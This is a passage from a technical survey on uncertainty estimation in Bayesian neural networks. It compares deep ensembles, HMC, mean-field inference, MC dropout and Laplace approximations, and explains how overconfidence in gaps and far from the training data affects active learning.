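On CIFAR-10, the one-basin ensemble scored only about a quarter of a point below the deep ensemble. On CIFAR-100, it achieved only about half of the deep ensemble's improvement over a single network.

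*Distillation*, in which one network learns to imitate another's output probabilities, closed most of the remaining gap. Lion and colleagues first trained a deep ensemble, then trained each network in the single basin to imitate a different member of it. They conclude that one basin contains much of what the other basins offer, but this is hard to find without learning from those basins.

Their accuracy figures leave it unclear how varied the distilled networks are. Distillation also improved the individual networks, which averaged 75.33% accuracy on CIFAR-100, and averaging their predictions added 2.2 points. When Lion and colleagues applied distillation to a deep ensemble as a control, averaging added 3.2 points. The one-basin networks therefore gained about a third less from averaging, which suggests that they disagreed less. In a separate measurement without this complication, disagreement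 fell as the networks became more closely connected.

The result weakens the claim that an accurate ensemble needs several basins, at least for convolutional networks. A larger gap remained for vision transformers, which reached 42.31% on Tiny ImageNet with distillation and 44.05% as a deep ensemble. The result offers less support for the usual single-mode approximations. Lion and colleagues note that Fort's local methods started from a finished solution, whereas their copies separated early in training. The Laplace approximation also starts from a finished solution. There is also little practical reason to train a deep ensemble just to imitate it with a method that needs less compute.

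If the separate basins were just reordered copies of one another, the right permutation of hidden units would bring the networks into one basin. Lion and colleagues tried this with five independently trained networks. At this network size, reordering did not merge the basins: with their better procedure, averaging the weights still gave accuracy 15 points below the networks' own on CIFAR-10 and 41 points below on CIFAR-100.

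### What the exact posterior predicts

Only a comparison with the exact posterior can show how much the networks' predictions should differ. For a deep image classifier, the closest available approximation to that posterior comes from the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) experiment by Izmailov and colleagues. They ran three chains on CIFAR-10 with a version of ResNet-20 and kept 240 samples from each. This took as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

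The table compares the predictions of HMC with those of methods that need less computation. Agreement is the share of test images for which both methods rank the same class first. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between their class probabilities, so 0 means identical predictions. In the HMC row, both measures compare one chain with the other two, which shows how closely any method could be expected to match HMC.

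| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64% | 94.01% | 0.074 | 70.91% |
| Single network | 83.44% | 85.48% | 0.190 | 71.04% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.45% | 88.75% | 0.136 | 75.40% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49% | 91.52% | 0.115 | 76.99% |

On ordinary test images, HMC was the most accurate of these methods, and the deep ensemble came closer to it than mean-field inference did. We would expect this if missing modes matter, but mean-field inference also gets the variance wrong within its mode, and the comparison doesn't separate the two errors.

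A single HMC chain predicted nearly as well as two or three chains with the same total computation. On a two-dimensional slice through weight space, samples from one chain appeared to lie on three separate peaks. Since a chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated modes, Izmailov and colleagues infer that the posterior has connected regions containing many different functions. For some test images, the true label's probability alternated between near 1 and near 0 along the chain. A Gaussian around one of those samples would probably miss the other answer, even though the chain can move between the two.

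The approximations (single networks, mean-field inference and deep ensembles) also made more confident predictions than HMC, with lower entropy. But HMC was underconfident relative to its accuracy on the test set, and deep ensembles and mean-field inference had the best match between confidence and accuracy. An approximation can therefore omit uncertainty that the exact posterior contains and still be better calibrated on familiar data.

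HMC was modestly better than the deep ensemble at recognising unfamiliar images. Given one CIFAR-10 image and one SVHN image, HMC ranked them correctly by confidence 88% of the time, and the ensemble did so 85% of the time. A specialised detection method that Izmailov and colleagues list for comparison reached 99%.

### Why more exact inference can predict worse

However, when Izmailov and colleagues corrupted the test images with noise, blur and similar distortions (last column of the table), HMC did no better than a single network on average, and the deep ensemble was six points more accurate. HMC also had poor log-likelihoods, a measure that improves when a model is less confident in its wrong predictions.

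*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traced the problem to weights that the training data do not constrain. In the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are always black, with value 0, so the weights attached to them never affect the fit and their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise lights up those pixels at test time, each posterior sample multiplies them by random weights. With 100 such pixels at full brightness and a prior standard deviation of α for each weight, a hidden unit's input shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10α.

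Ordinary training with a Gaussian prior pushes these unused weights towards zero, so the network ignores the pixels. A deep ensemble averages several networks trained this way, so it is protected too. The argument also applies to any fixed linear relationship among the inputs, and to the small image patches that a convolutional network processes. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, HMC was 44% accurate and a single trained network was 69% accurate.

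To fix this, they proposed a prior that gives the first layer's weights little variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. With this prior, HMC was competitive with deep ensembles on many, but not all, of the corrupted images. The original failure therefore came mostly from the prior, and covering more of the same posterior would not have fixed it.

Another finding goes further and suggests that a deliberately narrowed posterior can predict better. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled from

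$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto\big(p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

where $T$ is a temperature. Setting $T=1$ gives the ordinary posterior, and a lower temperature gives a sharper one, or *cold posterior*. At $T=0.1$, every training example counts ten times. Cooling also suppresses weaker modes. Suppose one mode's peak is 1 nat lower in log density than another's, which makes it 37% as high. At $T=0.1$ it is only 0.005% as high.

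Wenzel and colleagues found that a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 predicted best at temperatures below 0.1, and a text classifier trained on IMDB film reviews predicted best at roughly 0.01 to 0.2. At $T=1$, both models did worse than a single conventionally trained network. Wenzel and colleagues also noted that many papers on variational inference had narrowed the approximate posterior in a similar way, by giving the Kullback–Leibler term in the evidence lower bound a weight below 1.

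The explanation is disputed. Izmailov and colleagues reran the code without *data augmentation* (adding randomly cropped or flipped copies of the training images), and the effect disappeared. Their HMC runs on the film reviews had the best accuracy and log-likelihood at $T=1$. They suggest that augmentation in effect adds data that the standard formula doesn't count. But *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports that data augmentation, the prior and dataset curation (for instance, keeping only images whose labels are clear) can each produce the effect alone. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that the conditions under which the effect appears have been hard to identify.

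A good test score is therefore weak evidence that an approximation covers the posterior. A narrower distribution may score better because it compensates for a poor prior or for uncounted data. Testing on images from the same source as the training data also gives little information about uncertainty on other inputs, which is needed to choose what to label next.

### Disagreement or a better network?

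Deep ensembles might also predict well for a reason unrelated to posterior modes. Averaging several networks makes a stronger predictor, as does training one larger network. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single wider network that had nearly the same average score. Across images, their improvements over one ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on a newly collected test set with the same classes. These correlations were about as high as those between two ensembles, or two single networks, of matching performance.

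Abe and colleagues also measured how much the members of five-network ensembles disagreed. The members disagreed more on shifted images than on ordinary test images, as earlier work had found, but the individual networks were also less certain on the shifted images. When Abe and colleagues compared images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, nearly all of the difference in disagreement disappeared. This held across 13 ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

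This makes it harder to interpret disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. If disagreement measured a lack of relevant data, it should be higher on shifted images even after this adjustment. Abe and colleagues show that exact Bayesian inference behaves this way in a model where they could compute it. They conclude that the members of a deep ensemble are not true posterior samples, and they advise caution in using ensembles to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in later decisions.

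Their results are consistent with those of Fort and colleagues, because independent runs can disagree much more than local samples do while still disagreeing mainly on images that are difficult for each network. The shifted test sets also contained the same classes as the training data, so they were much closer to it than house numbers are to CIFAR-10. A larger network can replace an ensemble only for some purposes. Its BALD score is zero on every input, so an active-learning program would have to rank inputs by predictive entropy instead.

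### Comparisons on realistic data and in small models

Benchmarks built from real changes in data are harder than those built from artificial corruption. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) evaluated a wide range of methods on six such datasets, including photographs from new wildlife cameras and satellite images from later years. It tested each single-mode method alone and as an ensemble of separately trained copies. It also used a signed calibration error, accuracy minus confidence, which is negative when a model is overconfident.

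On the image classification tasks, ensembles were much more accurate and much better calibrated than single-mode methods, even though all the members started from the same pretrained network and differed at first only in their last layer. But on satellite images from the worst-performing region, every method, including ensembles, remained clearly overconfident. Where single-mode methods were already well calibrated, ensembling them tended to produce underconfident predictions.

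Ensembles brought almost no benefit on two text tasks with a pretrained transformer. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that all the members started close together and ended in the same mode, so training several copies may not be enough to find several modes.

Seligmann and colleagues also measured how close each method came to the HMC predictions on CIFAR-10. Several single-mode methods came closer than a deep ensemble, including MC dropout and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in training. Ensembles of such methods came closest. Describing the spread within a mode can therefore matter as much as visiting several modes, at least on images related to the training data. They acknowledge that other researchers have questioned this HMC reference because its chains don't agree well enough.

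In a 2026 review, Gillis and Trappenberg still rate methods that explore several modes as giving the strongest uncertainty estimates. But they also place some single-network methods in the top tier for detecting unfamiliar inputs. These methods measure how far an input lies from the training data, so they can flag it without relying on disagreement between networks.

HMC can be an unreliable reference even on small problems. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, fitted networks with up to 2,000 hidden units to noisy samples of a one-dimensional curve. HMC predicted the curve more accurately than mean-field inference, but its uncertainty intervals were too narrow. Outside the range of the training data, the wide networks' intervals almost never contained the true curve. Sheinkman and Wade suggest that the chains may have explored the posterior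 poorly. If so, HMC was missing modes too, and comparing a collapsed approximation with it would have made the approximation look better than it was.

Fisher and Marzouk avoid this difficulty by using a simplified network with a finite set of possible inner weights, so its predictive distribution can be computed exactly. They drew 200,000 settings of the inner weights at random and counted how many had a non-negligible posterior probability. With ten input variables, up to 98% did for some combinations of network width and training set size. With more input variables, often only one did when the number of hidden units was close to the number of training examples. The loss from keeping only one solution in an approximation depends heavily on the size of the network relative to the data.

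More data did not necessarily solve the problem. Fisher and Marzouk designed their second set of experiments so that every setting fitted the training data equally well. When they increased the size of the training set, the network width and the number of inputs in proportion, the variance of the predictive distribution grew.

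## Overconfidence between and beyond the training data

Networks can be overconfident both in the gaps between clusters of training data and far outside all the clusters, even when the approximate posterior isn't missing any modes.

### The gap between two clusters

Consider a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units:

$$f(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\psi(a_i(x))+b,\qquad \psi(a)=\max(0,a)$$

Each $a_i(x)$ is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and the $w_i$ are the output weights. If the training data form two separate clusters, many functions fit both clusters but differ in between, so the predictive variance should rise in the gap. Foong and colleagues call this rise *in-between uncertainty*. They prove that MC dropout and mean-field variational inference can produce only very little of it in a network of this kind.

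For MC dropout, they prove that the variance $\mathbb{V}[f(x)]$ is a convex function of $x$, provided dropout isn't applied to the inputs. A convex function never rises above the straight line between two points on its graph, so the variance inside the gap can't exceed the larger of the variances at its two edges.

The proof is short. Dropout acts on each hidden unit separately, so the only random quantities are the output weights, and these are independent. The variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances:

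$$\mathbb{V}[f(x)]=\sum_i \mathbb{V}[w_i]\,\psi(a_i(x))^2+\mathbb{V}[b]$$

The function $\psi(a)^2$ is 0 for negative $a$ and $a^2$ for positive $a$, so it is convex in $a$. Each $\psi(a_i)^2$ is also convex in $x$, because $a_i$ is a linear function of $x$ plus a constant. Variances are never negative, so the sum is convex too.

The proof fails if the weights are correlated. Suppose the hidden units are $\psi(x+1)$, $\psi(x)$ and $\psi(x-1)$, with output weights $s$, $-2s$ and $s$, where $s$ is standard Gaussian. The function is then a tent with height $s$ at 0 and is exactly zero outside the interval from −1 to 1, so its variance is 1 in the middle of the gap and 0 at both edges. If the three weights keep their variances (1, 4 and 1) but become independent, the variance at 0 is still 1, but it rises to 8 at $x=1$ and 26 at $x=2$ because the contributions no longer cancel outside the gap.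 To fit data at $x=1$, an approximation with independent weights must shrink the weights' variances, which also removes the uncertainty in the gap.

For mean-field variational inference, the first-layer weights are random too, and the bound is slightly weaker. Let $r$ be a point on the line segment between $p$ and $q$. Foong and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{V}[f(r)]\le\mathbb{V}[f(p)]+\mathbb{V}[f(q)]$$

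if one of two conditions holds:

- The segment passes through the origin, and $r$ is closer to the origin than $p$ and $q$ are.
- The segment crosses a plane on which one input is zero, at a right angle, and $r$ is closer to that plane than $p$ and $q$ are.

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both ends, it can be at most about 0.14 at $r$. The origin often lies between clusters, because practitioners usually shift their data to have a mean of zero.

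The proof splits the variance into two parts. The part due to the output weights is convex, as before. The other part is a sum over hidden units, because the units are independent under the mean-field assumption. Along such a segment, the variance of each unit's output grows with distance from zero on one side, and is at least as large there as at the same distance on the other side. If a unit's variance grows to the right, its variance at $r$ is therefore no larger than at the right-hand end, and the same holds at the left-hand end for units whose variance grows to the left. Adding up all the contributions gives the bound.

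Neither result depends on the data, the prior or the training objective. Foong and colleagues confirmed this by training networks with 50 hidden units to match a given variance curve directly, without using the evidence lower bound, and both approximations still gave too little variance in the middle. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2021), in *The Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, add that a cold posterior or a different divergence would not help.

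### Why the approximation is at fault

A convex variance can be correct, as it is in exact Bayesian linear regression. Independent weights can also preserve in-between uncertainty. The 2021 talk by Foong and colleagues includes a linear model built from bell-shaped features spaced evenly along the input axis. Mean-field inference was overconfident about this model's weights, but its predictions were quite accurate and had more variance in the gap. A bell-shaped feature in the gap has almost no effect on the fit elsewhere, so its weight can remain uncertain. By contrast, a ReLU unit keeps growing in one direction, so changing its weight also changes the fit at distant data.

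Showing that the approximation is at fault therefore requires knowing what exact inference would give for the same network. Foong and colleagues used a two-dimensional regression problem with data clustered around (−1, −1) and (1, 1). HMC and the infinite-width Gaussian process gave much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them, while mean-field inference and MC dropout gave no more uncertainty in the gap than at the data.

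Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) isolated the cause more directly in an earlier experiment, reported in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*. They trained the first layer of a ReLU network in the ordinary way and kept it fixed. Independent Gaussians on the output weights gave a variance that was convex in the input, while a full-covariance Gaussian on the same weights restored in-between uncertainty. Both approximations have a single mode, so the missing uncertainty came from ignoring correlations between the weights, not from omitting other modes.

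In the same workshop paper, Foong and colleagues tested whether this matters on real data. Researchers often compare Bayesian networks on small regression datasets from the UCI repository, with test points chosen at random. These points tend to lie near training points, so they reveal little about predictions in gaps. Foong and colleagues instead sorted each dataset by one input at a time, held out the middle third for testing and trained on the rest.

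Mean-field inference did well on the random splits, but both it and ordinary training failed badly on the gap splits of two datasets, energy and naval. The ordinary network's average log-likelihood there was dozens or hundreds of nats worse than that of a Laplace approximation with full covariance, which treats the network as linear in its weights near the trained solution. Ordinary training was competitive with the Bayesian methods on the gap splits of the power, protein and wine datasets, so a gap in the inputs causes serious errors only if the function behaves unexpectedly there.

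### How large the error is

Foong and colleagues measured overconfidence relative to exact inference with the ratio

$$\gamma(x)=\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{V}_{\mathrm{GP}}[f(x)]}{\mathbb{V}_{q}[f(x)]}}$$

where the numerator is the Gaussian process's variance and the denominator is the approximation's. A ratio of 1 means that the two agree, and a ratio of 10 means that the approximation's standard deviation is ten times too small. They computed it at 300 points along the line through both clusters, for networks with one to ten hidden layers of 50 units.

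Mean-field inference and MC dropout were often overconfident by an order of magnitude between the clusters of training data, but were somewhat underconfident at the clusters. Foong and colleagues could run HMC only for one and two hidden layers, where it stayed close to the Gaussian process. Adding layers did not bring mean-field inference or MC dropout closer to the Gaussian process.

With a smaller prior variance, both methods tended to be less overconfident in the gap and more underconfident at the data, especially in deeper networks. The pattern also appeared with five-dimensional inputs and randomly placed clusters, where the mean-field theorem doesn't apply. In one-layer networks, the approximations were often more confident between the clusters than at them.

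The ratios are less certain for deeper networks, where HMC couldn't confirm the Gaussian process as a reference, but the error is already large at one and two layers.

### Whether depth helps

The two theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer. For two hidden layers, Foong and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide ReLU network with a mean-field posterior can match any continuous mean function and any continuous, non-negative variance function at the same time, as closely as desired, on a bounded region of inputs. The same is true of MC dropout if it doesn't drop inputs.

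The mean-field construction needs only two units in the second hidden layer. The first outputs the desired mean $g(x)$, up to a constant, and the second outputs the square root of the desired variance $h(x)$. Nearly all the weights have tiny variances. The exception is the output weight on the second unit, which is a standard Gaussian variable $\gamma$ (unrelated to the ratio above). The network then computes

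$$f(x)\approx g(x)+\gamma\sqrt{h(x)}$$

which has mean $g(x)$ and variance $h(x)$. However, one random number now determines the deviation from the mean at every input. The variance is right at each point, but the predictions at different points are perfectly correlated, which need not be true of the exact posterior.

Depth is not enough if dropout also switches off inputs. In a network with a single input and a dropout rate of 5%, at least 5% of the sampled networks ignore the input, so each of them gives a constant output. Foong and colleagues prove that if the standard deviation is below 0.1 at two input values, the mean predictions at those values can't differ by more than about 1.3, however deep the network is.

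*Liberty or Depth* (Farquhar, Smith and Gal, 2020) gives a fuller version of the argument that depth can make up for independent weights. In a network without nonlinearities, the layers multiply into a single matrix, and with three or more layers, any two of its entries can be correlated. Three such layers can also reproduce the matrix-variate Gaussian, a common approximation that models correlations explicitly. Not every correlation pattern is possible, because a full covariance matrix has many more free parameters than three mean-field layers.

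Near a given input, a network with piecewise-linear units acts as a matrix that varies with the sampled weights. In his 2022 thesis, Farquhar examined 20 entries of this matrix for a network trained on pictures of clothing. Twelve had distributions with several modes, although the approximate posterior had only one mode in weight space. A single mode over the weights can therefore produce several distinct local behaviours.

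Farquhar also tested whether describing an exact posterior requires correlations between weights. He ran HMC on networks with about 1,000 parameters, then fitted two Gaussians to the samples, one with correlations and one without. Leaving out correlations lost a lot of information in shallow networks and very little in deeper ones. He deliberately analysed one mode at a time, by fitting a mixture of Gaussians and keeping its heaviest component, so the test doesn't measure the error from missing other modes.

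On large image classifiers, the evidence for Farquhar's view is mixed. In published ImageNet results that he collected, DenseNet-161 had the same accuracy (78.6%) with a diagonal Gaussian as with a partly correlated one, but its calibration error was higher with the diagonal Gaussian (0.046 against 0.020). In a ResNet-18 comparison that used two different training methods, the diagonal approximation had the lower calibration error (0.029 against 0.080). Foong and colleagues object that good benchmark results do not establish that posterior inference is accurate, and cold posteriors are an example of this.

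Farquhar replies that the one-layer theorem is weaker than it looks. It covers regression but not classification, and it bounds the variance only along certain lines, which change if the inputs are shifted or rotated. Extending the bound to a box around the origin requires adding up the variances at all the box's corners. A ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners, so the variance inside could be 1,024 times the average at the corners without violating the bound.

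He also trained a three-layer mean-field network on 1,500 points in two separate intervals, and it did show in-between uncertainty, though less than HMC did. He had chosen the temperature from a range between 0.1 and 100 to balance the prior against the data. The result therefore shows that a deep mean-field network can have uncertainty in a gap, but not that training with the ordinary evidence lower bound, without this adjustment, would produce it.

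### What the training objective prefers

Foong and colleagues tested the objective itself by starting from a good solution. They first trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units to match the Gaussian process's mean and variance, including the higher variance in the gap. They then blended in the evidence lower bound in steps of 10%, and finally optimised the bound alone for 100,000 iterations. The in-between uncertainty disappeared for both mean-field inference and MC dropout, even though the data came from the Gaussian process and the model was therefore suitable for them. They conclude that the objective is at least partly at fault.

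The form of the bound suggests why. Extra variance in the gap doesn't improve the fit at the training inputs, and the construction above incurs a large penalty for distance from the prior because it needs nearly all the weights to have very narrow distributions. Narrowing one weight's Gaussian to a hundredth of the prior's standard deviation adds about 4.1 nats to the penalty. A network with one input and two hidden layers of 50 units has 2,701 weights and biases, so narrowing all of them would add about 11,000 nats. Farquhar acknowledges that the weight distributions in his own, more general proof may also have a very poor evidence lower bound.

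The two sides therefore disagree more about what training finds than about what deep mean-field networks can represent. Results on small regression problems support Foong and colleagues' more pessimistic view. The question was harder to settle for large networks because, as they noted in 2021, reliable references for the exact posterior were very difficult to obtain. In their study of active learning on the naval dataset, covered in the next section, they found that the problem was milder in deeper networks but still present.

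### Far from all the data

Beyond the training data, the problem begins with the network itself, before any approximation of the posterior. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied what happens when one multiplies an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. For almost every $x$, the probability of some class $k$ approaches certainty:

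$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{r}e^{f_r(\alpha x)}}=1$$

The $f_r$ are the network's *logits*, its raw scores for the classes. The theorem requires only that no two classes' logits have exactly the same slope in any of the network's linear regions, which is almost always true of a trained network.

This happens because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each unit is either on or off, and for a fixed pattern of on and off units, the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. These patterns divide the input space into finitely many convex regions. A straight line that leaves a convex region can't return to it, so a ray from the origin changes region only finitely many times. After the last change, every logit changes linearly with $\alpha$. The difference between the logit with the largest slope and each of the others then grows without limit, so its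 softmax probability approaches 1.

For example, suppose that in the outermost region the logit of "cat" exceeds that of "dog" by $0.1\alpha$. The network gives "cat" a probability of 73% at $\alpha=10$, 99.3% at $\alpha=50$ and 99.995% at $\alpha=100$. These probabilities come from extrapolating the logit difference linearly, and no training example supports them.

*Temperature scaling*, a common correction that divides all logits by a constant, only moves the overconfidence farther from the data. Dividing by 2 makes the same confidence appear at twice the distance. Hein and colleagues show that in networks built from bell-shaped features, the probabilities instead become equal far from the data, because all of these features approach zero there.

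Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how far they had to scale random noise images before a classifier became 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN house numbers. When they moved the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, the classifiers were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

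They also trained networks to give equal probabilities to noise images, including noise altered to make the network as confident as possible. For a CIFAR-10 network, this lowered the average confidence on images of house numbers from 80% to 26%. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which look more like its training data, the average stayed at 76%. Scaling the noise could still produce 99.9% confidence, though the median scaling factor needed rose to 45.

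Averaging several networks changes the limit. Along a given ray, each member of a deep ensemble assigns some class a probability that approaches 100%, so the ensemble's probability for a class approaches the share of members that predict it. This share is 60% if three of five members predict the class and 100% if all of them do.

### Spreading the weights around one solution

A Gaussian around a single solution can also limit confidence far from the data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) shows this for two-class problems. In the simplest version, all layers except the last are fixed and turn an input $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x)$. The last layer's weights $w$ have a Gaussian posterior with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, so the logit $w^\top\phi$ is also Gaussian, with mean $m=\mu^\top\phi$ and variance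 $v=\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$.

The predicted probability is the average of the logistic function $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$ over this Gaussian. It has no exact formula, but a good approximation takes three steps:

1. Replace $\sigma(a)$ with $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The factor $\sqrt{\pi/8}$ gives both curves the same slope at 0.
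2. Average over $a$. Since $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable $Z$ is below $\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a$, the average is the probability that $Z-\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a$ is negative. This difference is Gaussian with mean $-\sqrt{\pi/8}\,m$ and variance $1+\pi v/8$, so the average equals $\Phi\big(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,m/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}\big)$.
3. Change $\Phi$ back to the logistic function, which gives a probability of $\sigma(z)$ with

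$$z(x)=\frac{\mu^\top\phi(x)}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x)}}$$

$z$ has the same sign as the original logit, so the predicted label never changes, but uncertainty about the weights shrinks $z$ towards zero.

Now suppose that the features grow in proportion to a number $\delta$. The numerator grows like $\delta$, and so does the denominator once the 1 inside the square root becomes negligible. Their ratio settles at a constant, so the confidence stays below 1. With one feature and one weight of mean 1, the results are:

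| Size of the feature | Weight known exactly | Weight variance 0.25 | Weight variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.2% | 70.0% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95.4% | 82.9% |
| 100 | Almost exactly 100% | 96.0% | 83.1% |
| Limit | 100% | 96.1% | 83.1% |

For a variance of 1, the limiting logit is $1/\sqrt{\pi/8}\approx1.60$. Reducing the variance to 0.25 halves the weight's standard deviation and doubles the limiting logit to 3.19, so the probability left for the other class falls from 17% to 4%. A single Gaussian mode limits confidence far from the training data, but a narrow one limits it only weakly. Underestimating the variance can therefore cause overconfidence here even when no mode is missing.

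Missing a mode makes the overconfidence worse. Suppose the exact posterior has a second, equally probable mode at −1, also with variance 0.25. Far from the training data, the first mode gives "yes" a probability of 96% and the second gives it 4%. The correct average is 50%, but an approximation that covers only the first mode gives 96%.

Even a wide Gaussian usually won't bring the confidence down to 50%. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) explain in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* that the variance of the logit grows only with the square of the distance, so its standard deviation grows at the same rate as its mean. They propose adding a Gaussian process whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. This process corresponds to infinitely many ReLU units placed further and further out. In the one-feature example, a logit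 variance equal to the cube of the feature's size would give 54% confidence at size 100, and the confidence would approach 50% as the size increased.

### How well the bound works on real classifiers

Kristiadi and colleagues tested the first approach by applying Laplace approximations to image classifiers. The table gives average confidence on random noise images whose pixel values were multiplied by 2,000. A classifier that gave every class equal probability would have 10% confidence for the first three datasets and 1% for CIFAR-100. The all-layer version in the table models correlations among weights in the same layer.

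| Training data | Ordinary network | Last-layer Laplace | All-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| SVHN | 98.7% | 27.5% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 37.1% |

The last-layer method worked well on three datasets and hardly at all on MNIST. Kristiadi and colleagues' theorem covers two classes, so it doesn't strictly apply here, but the MNIST result is what one would expect from a posterior that is too narrow relative to its mean. Tuning also helped the method on the other three datasets, because they chose the prior variance to keep confidence high on validation data and low on uniform noise, and the test images were scaled-up noise of the same kind.

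For more realistic inputs, the gains were smaller. The last-layer method lowered a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers from 62.5% to 45.9%, but it also lowered confidence on CIFAR-10 test images, from 97.1% to 92.8%. The probability that a familiar image received higher confidence than an unfamiliar one rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%. A program that picks the most uncertain inputs depends on this ranking, so lowering confidence almost everywhere would change its choices very little.

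### When new inputs have familiar features

$z(x)$ depends on the input only through its features. If the earlier layers map a new input onto the same features as a familiar one, both get the same prediction with the same confidence. This is called *feature collapse*, and no posterior over the last layer alone can correct it, even an exact one that covers every mode.

For example, suppose a network receives two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, but $x_2$ is 0 throughout the training data. Training with a penalty on large weights leads to the single feature $\phi(x)=\max(0,x_1)$. Let the last-layer weight have a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.25. At the familiar input (2, 0), the logit has mean 6 and variance 1, which gives a confidence of 99.4%. The input (2, 100) is far from all the training data, but its feature value is the same, so the confidence is also 99.4%.

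The limit on confidence far from the training data doesn't help in this case, because it takes effect when the features grow, and here they don't change. BALD can't detect the problem either, because each sampled last layer makes the same prediction for both inputs.

A posterior over all the layers could detect an input with $x_2=100$. The data leave the weight on $x_2$ unconstrained, so networks sampled from the posterior would respond differently to this input, as they did to noisy images in the HMC experiments. This variation is useful for deciding what to label, but it can ruin a prediction if $x_2$ is irrelevant. Another remedy, covered in a later section, is to train features that preserve distances between inputs.

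### Sorting the failures by cause

An overconfident prediction can have several causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. Adding modes, for instance by training a deep ensemble, helps with some causes more than others.

| Cause | Effect | Would more modes help? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing modes | The approximation leaves out solutions that predict differently | Yes |
| Restricted family | Independent weights can't produce variance in a gap | Yes, if the modes' mean predictions differ there |
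| Point estimate | Confidence approaches 100% far from the data | Partly, because the ensemble's confidence becomes a vote |
| Features | A new input has the same features as a familiar one | Only if the networks have different feature extractors |

Restricted families belong in a separate row because the remedy can be a better approximation around the same mode, as the experiment with a full-covariance last layer shows. However, an ensemble can also help, because a mixture of networks doesn't have to satisfy the variance bound that the one-layer theorems place on each network. If two mean-field networks predict 1 and −1 in the gap, each with a variance of 0.01, their equally weighted mixture has a variance of 1.01. An improvement from ensembling therefore doesn't prove that missing modes caused the original error.

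Optimising the evidence lower bound can worsen the second problem by removing uncertainty that a deeper mean-field network can represent. A more expressive variational family may then help little unless the objective also changes.

Shared features can also undermine an ensemble. If every member uses the same frozen feature extractor and trains only its own last layer, the members can differ only in how they map features to predictions. When an input's features match those of a training example, their predictions will agree roughly as closely as they do on that example, and adding more members won't change this.

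## Active learning with overconfident uncertainty

When a model is confident but wrong about part of the input space, uncertainty-based sampling requests no labels there. The next round of training then contains nothing to correct the mistake, so the model usually stays confident and the sampling skips the region again. Labels from other regions may change the predictions there, but the sampling method does not select them for that purpose.

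Suppose the model is overconfident in a region that contains 5% of the unlabelled pool, and the budget is 50 labels. Random selection labels at least one input from the region with probability $1-0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. An active learner that always ranks the region's inputs below others labels none of them. Overconfidence can therefore make active learning worse than random selection.

Uncertainty-based sampling depends only on how the inputs rank by uncertainty, so uniform overconfidence does no harm. If a model's standard deviations are all ten times too small, sampling selects the same inputs as it would with the correct values. Missing modes change the ranking, and so does the failure of mean-field inference and MC dropout to show higher uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of training data.

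### Mode collapse as a diagnosis

Pop and Fulop blamed mode collapse for MC dropout's failures in active learning. In their MNIST experiment, they scored images by a convolutional network's uncertainty across 100 dropout passes. The initial images were balanced across the ten digits, but those later selected using these scores came disproportionately from a few digits. The skew was most extreme early on, when only about 100 images were labelled.

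This skew could be sensible if some digits are harder to recognise than others. To check, Pop and Fulop trained the same architecture on all 60,000 training images and ranked the test images by that network's uncertainty. The oversampled digits were not the ones with the highest uncertainty. The actively trained networks also didn't classify the oversampled digits any better. The uncertainty ranking is limited evidence, though, because a digit can be hard to recognise from ten examples and easy from 6,000.

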